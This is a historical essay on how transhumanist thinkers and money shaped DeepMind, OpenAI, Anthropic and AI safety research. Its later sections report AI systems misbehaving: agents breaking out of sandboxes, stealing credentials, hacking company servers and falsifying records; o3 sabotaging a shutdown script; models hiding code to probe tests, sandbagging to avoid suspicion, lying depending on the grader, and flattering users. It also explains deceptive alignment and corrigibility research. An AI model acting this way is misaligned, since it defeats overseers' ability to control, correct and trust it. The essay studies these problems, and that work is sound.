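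Hans Moravec is harder to classify because he worked on robotics and transhumanist ideas at the same time. In 1979, while he was already writing about moving minds into machines, his camera-guided cart crossed a room full of chairs at Stanford in about five hours. He and Alberto Elfes later developed a way for robots to map their surroundings. The program divides the space into cells and, after each sensor reading, updates the probability that each cell is occupied. Roboticists still use such maps. The method relies on ordinary probability theory, so engineers can use it without believing that minds can be moved into machines.

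Moravec's forecasts did draw on both interests. In a 1998 article for the *Journal of Transhumanism*, he estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to match a brain. He judged that programs could do the retina's work with about a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he put the whole brain at roughly 10^14 instructions per second. He argued that AI had disappointed people mainly because its computers had been only about as powerful as an insect's nervous system. McCarthy and colleagues had thought the lack of good programs was a bigger obstacle than the machines. Moravec has turned out to be closer to the truth. Although his estimate didn't explain how to build a mind, it gave people who wanted to build one a reason to think it might happen in their lifetimes.

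### Where the term "AGI" came from

The goal of building a machine with all the abilities of a human mind is at least as old as the Dartmouth proposal. But by the 1990s most researchers had settled for programs that did one thing well, and people who still held the original goal needed another name for it.

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a Foresight Institute conference. Gubrud used the term for systems that equal or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a person. They might run a mine or plan a battle, and they wouldn't have to be conscious.

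Gubrud worried about an arms race. If self-copying factories could double in number every fifteen minutes, a country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and face sixteen times as many weapons, so every country would want to start first. He thought AI could produce much the same danger without nanotechnology, because people limit the speed of military production, and a fully automated war machine would not tire or refuse orders. He wanted arms control and eventually a single international security system.

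The term "artificial general intelligence", which names the goal that several companies are now racing towards, first appeared in Gubrud's warning about a race. Gubrud took a good deal from transhumanists, citing Drexler on assemblers, Moravec on when computers would overtake brains and Vinge on the singularity. But he also criticised them. He dismissed the hope of escaping into space as an unrealistic fantasy, and in 2010 he published an essay called "Why Transhumanism Won't Work".

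Hardly anyone noticed. The term spread because of Ben Goertzel, who was himself a transhumanist. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked his friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI", but Goertzel disliked the implication that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers used the phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. Other computer scientists adopted the term because they thought their field had become too narrow, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

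An annual AGI conference began in 2008, and transhumanists helped sustain it. Its best-paper prize in 2010 bore Kurzweil's name. According to the AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release*, the prize went to "Frontier Search", by Jürgen Schmidhuber and three colleagues, in a session on universal search that Legg chaired. A universal search tries every possible program and divides the computer's time among them by length, so that a program one bit longer gets half as much time. The mathematics comes from Ray Solomonoff and the Soviet computer scientist Leonid Levin. As with Moravec, transhumanists encouraged the work and gave it an audience, but the methods came from elsewhere.

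### DeepMind

Legg is the best-documented link between that small world and the companies. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is about how an ideal agent would behave in an environment it knows nothing about. It includes a definition of intelligence that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter:

intelligence of agent π = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

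Here V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. The agent scores well if it does well in many environments, and simpler ones count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. No computer can calculate the exact score, because no general method can find the shortest program.

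None of this depends on transhumanism either, but Legg had transhumanist support. After his doctorate, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute and a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, according to an event listing by estropico (2009). The listing advertised a talk he gave on Halloween 2009 to about fifty people at UKH+, a British transhumanist group.

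Legg's last slide described what he called the Halloween Scenario (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). He predicted that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on AGI modelled on the brain, but there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI. The groups would develop their programs on desktop computers that performed 10^15 operations per second, and the most promising groups would then get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. There, a program almost as capable as a person might suddenly become superintelligent. Supercomputers did reach that speed on schedule, and there was still no practical theory of Friendly AI, but no program suddenly became superintelligent. Within a year of the talk, Legg was helping to start a company to build AGI.

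His co-founder Demis Hassabis came by another route. He was a chess prodigy and then designed video games. According to The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he took a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought it would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint. In August 2010 he and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis starting to say that he would talk about approaches to building AGI, and stalling before he got out the letters.

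Hassabis wanted to meet Peter Thiel, an investor who also funded the Singularity Institute. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that Yudkowsky introduced them. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind, which began work that autumn. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested.

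DeepMind got people, an introduction and early money from transhumanist circles, but its aims are less clearly derived from them. In his 2026 history of DeepMind, quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Mallaby portrays him as wanting above all to understand nature. Hassabis did share one assumption with that crowd, that AI would be safest if a single project built it. He imagined elite scientists working in seclusion, on the model of the Manhattan Project and the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*. Thiel's motives were also mixed. He liked DeepMind partly because almost nobody else believed in it, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because he found it too expensive and too mainstream.

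Hassabis now talks about the singularity himself. In June 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back and realise they had been standing in its foothills. He may only have picked up a useful word, but the remark alone could easily give the false impression that he had been an Extropian.

### OpenAI

Elon Musk first took the danger of AI seriously because of Hassabis. The two met through Thiel's investment fund, and Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory about two years after DeepMind began. *The control key* (2023), an article in *Time*, describes their conversation. Musk said that a settlement on Mars could preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed on Earth. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind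 so that he could monitor it. *Neuron Makers* recounts that in August 2014 Musk tweeted that Bostrom's book was worth reading and that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, made the same case the following February. He described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post called "Machine intelligence, part 1", and praised Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post, he called for government regulation and thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher, and Luke Muehlhauser, who was running Yudkowsky's institute. These posts are much better evidence of a connection than a shared interest would be, because they show that Altman had read the argument and discussed it with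 people who had developed it.

In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In July 2015, according to Metz and colleagues, Musk argued about AI at his birthday party with Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Page thought that people would merge with intelligent machines and that the best kinds of intelligence would win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for objecting. Page sounds much more like a transhumanist than Musk does. A few months later, Musk started OpenAI with Altman and others, partly to stop Page.

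Altman has transhumanist hopes of his own. In his essay "The Merge" (2017), he predicts that people will be the first species to design their own descendants and says a merger with machines is probably the best that humanity can expect. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2018 that he had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that wanted to preserve brains for later uploading. Both came well after OpenAI's founding, so they can't prove why he started it. But his interest seems to be long-standing. "I've been waiting for this my whole life," he said of the singularity on a podcast in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

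Altman also needed researchers, and most of them had no connection with transhumanism. He pursued Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on neural networks with Hinton. In an interview quoted in Fortune (2025), Altman said that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. In other words, ordinary AI researchers still found the goal embarrassing, even though their methods were about to make it plausible.

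### Anthropic

Anthropic is less directly connected to transhumanism, since its founders' best-documented ties are to effective altruism. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker closely tied to that movement, gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

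Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models, including GPT-3. He disliked the company's deal with Microsoft because he thought it was making OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and some others at OpenAI asked the board to remove Altman and left when that failed. In 2021 about fifteen of them founded Anthropic, with Daniela Amodei as president. Tallinn led the first investment round. Most of the second, in 2022, came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist whom a court later convicted of fraud. Within two years Amazon and Google had promised far more than either round raised.

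Effective altruists had taken many of their ideas about AI from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which links them to transhumanism. But they had also restated those ideas without posthumans, as Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord did in their definition of existential catastrophe. A person could join Anthropic for effective altruist reasons and want only a future in which people stay alive and in charge. Daniela Amodei has since said that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

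### Did the warnings start the race?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI (also quoted in The Spectator's *The end is nigh*). Altman was needling one of his company's harshest critics, so the superlative is weak evidence. The details are more credible, because other people confirm the introduction to Thiel and Altman's own posts from 2015 repeat Yudkowsky's argument.

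A warning could have this effect on a reader who accepts that the first superintelligence may settle everyone's future and thinks somebody is bound to build one. If he trusts himself more than whoever is ahead, he should try to overtake them, and the next reader can reason the same way about him. DeepMind's founders believed they understood the risks better than others would. Musk and Altman didn't trust Google, and Amodei's group lost confidence in Altman. Drexler had given the same advice about nanotechnology in 1986, and for some years Yudkowsky had himself planned to build a superintelligence before anyone careless did. Transhumanists didn't invent this reasoning, since physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had already urged the American government to build one first.

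Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, saw no contradiction in it. He told Metz and colleagues that the technology had huge benefits and that the goal was to reduce the downsides without pausing it. That might have worked with one careful company, but each new company made success less likely, and Hassabis's hope of a single project ended when OpenAI was founded.

Safety research may also have helped to speed up AI development. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted machines to learn aims that nobody could write down. OpenAI later applied the technique to language models and found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI also used the technique to train ChatGPT.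 Christiano has argued that the effect on the pace of AI was small, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful.

Most of the ordinary causes had little to do with anyone's fears. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, entered a neural network in a competition to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million images using two graphics cards made for video games. The right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered the three of them $12 million to join it, and Hinton organised an auction. As Metz and colleagues tell it, DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft followed, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he wanted to work for Google. Baidu and Microsoft saw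 the value of this work without Bostrom's arguments, two years before his book came out.

OpenAI calculated that the largest training run of 2017 used about 300,000 times as much computing power as that network had. That same year, Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had its own chatbots before ChatGPT appeared but was slow to release them.

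Hinton had yet another reason for continuing his research. *Book review* quotes an exchange in which he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Many scientists would have pursued neural networks for that reason alone.

Still, the believers in AGI spent heavily on large language models sooner than richer companies did, while many well-informed people doubted that the models would lead anywhere. Bill Gates was still sceptical in 2022, until OpenAI showed him GPT-4 answering 59 out of 60 questions correctly on an advanced biology test. Belief in AGI was not enough by itself, since DeepMind had it too and underestimated the value of sheer scale in about 2019. But without OpenAI, Google would have had less reason to hurry. The warnings probably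 brought the race forward by some years and helped to decide who took part. Without them there would probably still have been a race, because the 2012 result was worth so much to companies that sold advertising and software.

Commercial pressure soon outweighed the founders' original motives. OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar, according to *Book review*. Millions of people began using it, and Google had to respond. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable, but his reviewer blames Musk and Altman and suspects that the companies cite competition with China mainly as an excuse. In 2026 Hassabis was calling for regulation to prevent a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. He told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the competitive environment was the most ferocious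 in history.

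## Which parts of today's safety research have transhumanist origins?

Most of the methods that safety researchers use came from machine learning, statistics and computer security. Transhumanists and rationalists mainly supplied predictions: that a capable machine would protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal, that it would resist correction, and that it might behave well in training for the wrong reasons. Nobody could test these predictions for years because no machine was capable enough. Researchers now test them on leading companies' models and have found some of the predicted behaviour, though often with a more ordinary explanation than the one originally proposed.

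### Wiener's warning

The cybernetician Norbert Wiener described the central problem of alignment in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*. He objected to the common assumption that people can always control a machine because they built it. IBM's checkers program could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener thought people might eventually understand everything such machines did, but perhaps too late for that understanding to matter.

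Wiener's most alarming example was a learning machine in charge of a nuclear war. Engineers would have to train it on a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. An automated bottle factory could fail in the same way. If it were programmed for maximum output, its owner might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to know beforehand that they have given it the aim they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

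He also saw why an off switch might not help. An operator has to know when to press it, and a fast machine may do the damage before anybody notices. He compared the operator to a patient who falls over because he can't feel where his legs are, even though his muscles work perfectly. And he compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both intelligent and obedient, although he can't be completely both.

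Wiener drew on control engineering, game-playing programs and stories about magic, such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". He mentions Samuel Butler but no transhumanist. Rationalists evidently did not usually draw on Wiener either, since the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* presents his overlap with the forum's themes as a striking find. One reader's surprise is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the later history. Hardly anyone built a research programme on Wiener's warning for the next forty years, and most of those who eventually did had started from Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky.

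### A cleaning robot

The paper that brought these worries into mainstream machine learning tried to do without superintelligence altogether. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to have a productive discussion of accidents, and that doing so could lead to vague speculation. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They illustrated five research problems with a robot that cleans offices:

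- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It can't ask people about every object before throwing it away, so it has to learn what they want from occasional checks.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
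- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Much of the paper is about why the obvious solutions fail, which an engineer can work on without any opinion about posthumans. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to the room since it started. But then the robot would also try to stop everyone else from moving anything. A better rule compares the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing. The designer then has to define "nothing", which is difficult if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because letting go would do harm.

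"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" places Bostrom's institute at Oxford and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community", and contrasts that community's more philosophical work with its own experiments. But it credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, with an earlier informal version of the side-effects problem, which he posted on LessWrong in 2012. It describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", a long-standing worry among futurists that a machine might stimulate its own reward signal as a rat presses a lever wired to its brain. The acknowledgements thank Shane Legg, Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, among many others. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn had helped to found, supported one author, Paul Christiano.

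Amodei and colleagues found plenty of earlier research on safe exploration and distributional shift, which statisticians and control engineers had studied for decades. They found less on side effects and reward hacking, two of the problems that futurists had been discussing. So the paper's argument doesn't depend on transhumanism, but people around Bostrom and Yudkowsky had a documented influence on some of its agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticized the paper on different grounds, matching three of its five problems with real cases to find out what the scheme leaves out.

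### The everyday methods

Most large AI companies now use learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT, to make their models helpful and polite. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict which of two answers people will prefer. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so an answer that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73 per cent of the time. The company then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores. The formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. But the motive for applying it to modern neural networks came partly from safety circles, since Christiano, who led that work in 2017, was close to the rationalists.

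The method rewards whatever people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Research on adversarial robustness, or keeping a system reliable when someone is trying to fool it, comes from computer security. By 2004 researchers were studying how spammers disguised their messages to get past filters that learn. In 2013 a team found that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network mistake one object for another. Attackers still have the advantage. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack. When the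 researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a neural network, and it resembles neuroscience. One popular tool, which breaks up a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, descends from a 1996 model of the brain's visual cortex. A simpler tool, the linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activity in one layer and checks whether that number predicts something of interest. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe what Anthropic found when it applied probes to Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were hard to cheat on, and the difference became clearer as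 training went on. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the program that scores its work, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that transparency is a core concern of AI ethics as well as AI safety.

Dangerous-capability testing also borrows from security, where companies have long paid experts to break into their own systems. Testers give a model tools and a difficult task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and measure how far it gets. But safety circles chose some of the questions. When METR's predecessor examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help, which security testers would not ask about ordinary software. The tests can also reveal misconduct that nobody set out to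 measure. METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Højmark and colleagues recount, found that the model hid code in its intermediate answers to extract information about the tests it would face. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had examined with the same software.

### A chess robot that resists being switched off

The question about copying and resources goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He explained its argument at the first AGI conference in March 2008, in a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using a chess-playing robot as a deliberately harmless example. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting shutdown, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

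Omohundro derived all this from one assumption, that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Suppose that a robot's only goal is to win chess games, and it expects to win 1,000 more if nobody interferes. There is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them, which would mean 100 fewer wins on average. If the robot can disable the switch in the time it takes to win 20 games, it can expect more wins by doing so, even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. By the same reasoning, it has reason to acquire extra computers, which would let it play more games. It also has reason to protect its goal, because it would win fewer chess games if somebody reprogrammed it to prefer checkers.

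He expected machines to pursue goals more consistently as they improved themselves. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one ticket after another and never be better off. A machine able to examine its own program would find such circular preferences and remove them. This part of his argument comes from economics, specifically the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann helped develop.

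The argument's audience came from transhumanist circles. The conference was part of Ben Goertzel's effort to revive interest in AGI, and a transhumanist website published the transcript. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman, who later worked at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute, with one exception to his argument. Shulman had pointed out that a machine might give itself a desire for revenge so that others would be afraid to harm it.

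Outsiders were less impressed. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, summarised Omohundro's argument as a claim that a machine's goals will always justify the means. By then, chess programs had been beating world champions for two decades without trying to escape. Omohundro's defenders could answer that those programs modelled only the board, so they could not take into account that someone might switch them off. That answer is fair, but it also meant that no machine existing in 2018 could count as evidence against the argument.

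Existing AI systems can now escape containment. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now leads Microsoft's AI division, describes a case in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). About 1,200 AI agents, each in what should have been a sealed container, were trying to get the highest possible score on a benchmark. They built a message board inside an internal software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to score better. They also falsified records of what they had done.

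The agents stole credentials because it helped with the goal they had, as Omohundro predicted, though nobody had made stealing them a goal. Some agents also seem to have given up their own survival when that served their goal better. This fits Omohundro's theory, in which survival matters only as a means. Agents acting as coordinators assigned others that were about to run out of computing budget to experiments that would help the rest, and one agent was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

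The agents behaved as Omohundro predicted, but this doesn't prove his theory. He imagined a machine that works out from first principles that resources are useful. The agents may instead have learned to cheat in training, where tricks that raise a score earn a reward, or have imitated the many hackers in the text they learned from. The difference matters because a company can try to train away a learned habit, but an agent would keep reaching a conclusion that follows from almost any goal.

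### Machines that accept correction

In 2010, Armstrong proposed a way to remove a machine's reason to resist its off switch. Suppose a machine gets 100 points for finishing a job and 10 for being shut down. It will then try to stop anyone from pressing the switch. If its designers add a bonus of 90 points whenever someone presses the switch, the machine gets 100 either way and has no reason to interfere.

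In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Armstrong, Yudkowsky and two colleagues from MIRI explained why making a machine indifferent to its shutdown button isn't enough. A corrigible machine, in their sense, cooperates when its makers try to correct it. An indifferent machine has no reason to block the button or to keep it working. If maintaining the button lowers its score by even a tenth of a point, the machine will let it break. It might also build a second machine that has no button. The four could not find a set of goals that met all their requirements. Wiener had seen the conflict between intelligence and obedience, but this attempt to describe it mathematically came from the people around Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

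In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety organisation in California, tested whether commercial models would allow themselves to be shut down. Each model had to solve a series of easy maths problems, and partway through it was told that asking for the next problem would cause a script to shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 attempts, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown.

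Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, investigated why o3 had sabotaged the shutdown. They suspected that the model was confused about whether the maths problems or the shutdown took priority. When they told it explicitly that the shutdown did, the sabotage stopped completely. This is strong evidence against the idea that o3 was trying to stay alive. It suggests a more modest failure, in which a model trained to finish tasks treats an off switch as another obstacle. Even so, an operator whose instructions were imperfect would still be unable to turn the model off.

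### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons

The most worrying of these hypotheses is deceptive alignment. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and changes course once nobody can stop it. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, and four colleagues explained how ordinary training might produce such a system. Training rewards a model for what it does, which doesn't directly reveal whether the model shares its designers' aims. A model that had other aims and understood its situation would expect training to change those aims if it misbehaved, so it would do what the designers wanted until training ended.

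Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to test part of this. They study reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker and an honest model behave identically when the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

The researchers first tested stylistic preferences. They wrote thousands of fake documents, including company memos, news articles and training manuals, about an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses more single quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference. The documents had to give the two authorities opposing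 preferences because, in early trials that described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it.

To test the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. In most tests, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, though the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

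The team then applied the method to four saved copies of o3 from different stages of its training, all before any safety training. Each stage needed 36 separately trained models, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later copies sided more with the grader. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leaders, changed comparatively little, so the later copies had not simply become better at absorbing fake documents.

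The last experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. Some of the fake documents said the grader wanted finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, while others said the opposite.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
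|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | About 70 |

The late copy broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even without any fake documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The belief that the grader valued honesty stopped it from lying, while the wishes of OpenAI's leaders made little difference. The gap between the early and late copies also appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

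This is good evidence that training by reward can produce models whose honesty depends on who is grading. It is weaker evidence of deceptive alignment, because the method cannot distinguish a model that simply pursues reward from one that pleases the grader to protect a different goal, as Hubinger's hypothesis requires. The copies of o3 also had no safety training, so the results do not describe the product OpenAI sold. But Højmark and colleagues point out that safety training might only teach a reward-seeker what graders want to see. They also cite a case of concealment in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained an answer key without permission and deliberately submitted a slightly worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

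### The welfare of AI systems

Among current safety research topics, concern for the welfare of machines has the most openly transhumanist origins. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 called for the well-being of all sentience, including artificial intellects. Bostrom's estimate of how many people the universe could hold depended on counting minds in computers as people. In *Superintelligence*, he warned that a machine might create and destroy huge numbers of conscious simulations while thinking. But philosophers had reached the question independently. Hilary Putnam wrote about the civil rights of robots in 1964, and the modern animal movement had made it normal to ask whether a being can suffer before asking what species it belongs to.

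The topic is now company policy. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, deals mostly with propaganda, weapons, surveillance and similar abuses, but it also bans abusive behaviour towards the company's models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty for no discernible purpose. Users may still lose their temper with Claude, write dark fiction with it or test it. Anthropic had already told Claude, in the document it uses to shape the model's character, that the company did not know whether Claude's interests matter morally.

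Suleyman had attacked this approach three weeks before the rule appeared. His best argument is that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on a text that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so Claude is repeating its training when it expresses that uncertainty. He is right that such statements are no evidence of an inner life. By the same reasoning, if a company trained a model to deny having feelings, its denials would be no evidence that it lacked them.

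Suleyman also thinks that consciousness probably depends on biology, because it evolved to keep living bodies alive and AI systems have no bodies to regulate. The transhumanist inheritance matters most on this question. Anyone who expects to survive uploading has to believe that a mind could run on a computer, and can then hardly rule out that some program already has one. But many philosophers since the 1960s have held the same view of the mind without wanting to be uploaded.

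Suleyman's third argument is that a machine which believes it has rights may feel entitled to resist its owners' control. He asks readers to imagine the 1,200 agents believing that people had unjustly imprisoned them. He made a similar point on a podcast after Anthropic announced its rule, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). Researchers could test this claim without settling what consciousness is. Højmark and colleagues say that their method would work for other tendencies, so a team could train one copy of a model on documents that say AI systems have rights and another on documents that say they have none, then compare how readily each accepts a shutdown. If Suleyman is right, two branches of safety research with the same transhumanist origins are in conflict.

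### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would include outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

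Bostrom's "differential technological development" has a similar aim, but it concerns the order in which technologies arrive, while Amodei's wait controls the speed of one. The wait would serve Bostrom's purpose if researchers used it to make the new model safer, but not if they merely started that work later. Protective and dangerous technologies are also harder to separate than Bostrom's advice suggests. Learning from human feedback was a safety technique that also made chatbots worth selling, and Højmark and colleagues needed copies of a powerful model to study reward-seeking at all.

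A 90-day wait would be easy to justify even for someone who cares only about people now alive. For such a person, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about sixteen months of delay, even if superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived. A 90-day wait would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about a fifth of a percentage point. If companies waited after every new model, each wait would have to reduce the risk by about another fifth of a point.

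Pacing also has precedents outside transhumanism. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, and scientists resumed most of them after agreeing on precautions at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. Regulators make drug companies finish one stage of trials before starting the next. Wiener had also rejected the naive assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. But Amodei's proposal takes effect when a model is about to help build its successor, which is the loop in Good's argument. Transhumanists kept discussing that argument when few other people were interested.

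### What dropped out

Mind uploading, human enhancement and cryonics have almost disappeared from AI safety research. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists work by Bostrom's institute and MIRI on how machines might learn human preferences, tamper with their own rewards or reason about hypothetical situations, but none on scanning brains or enhancing people.

Human enhancement once seemed a way to keep up with machines, but a genetically enhanced baby would need at least twenty years to become a researcher. Mind uploading lost its urgency when language models arrived first. Nanotechnology is now mainly an example of what a superintelligence might invent, while safety testers concentrate on hacking and biological weapons, which they can measure. Some early AI safety enthusiasts came from cryonics, which contributed nothing else to the field. The belief that a computer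 could hold a mind has lasted best, because it applies to language models as easily as to uploads.

| Strand | Main origin | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Statistics and machine learning, with a motive partly from safety circles | In 2025 GPT-4o learned to flatter its users |
| Adversarial robustness | Computer security | Adaptive attacks broke most of twelve defences |
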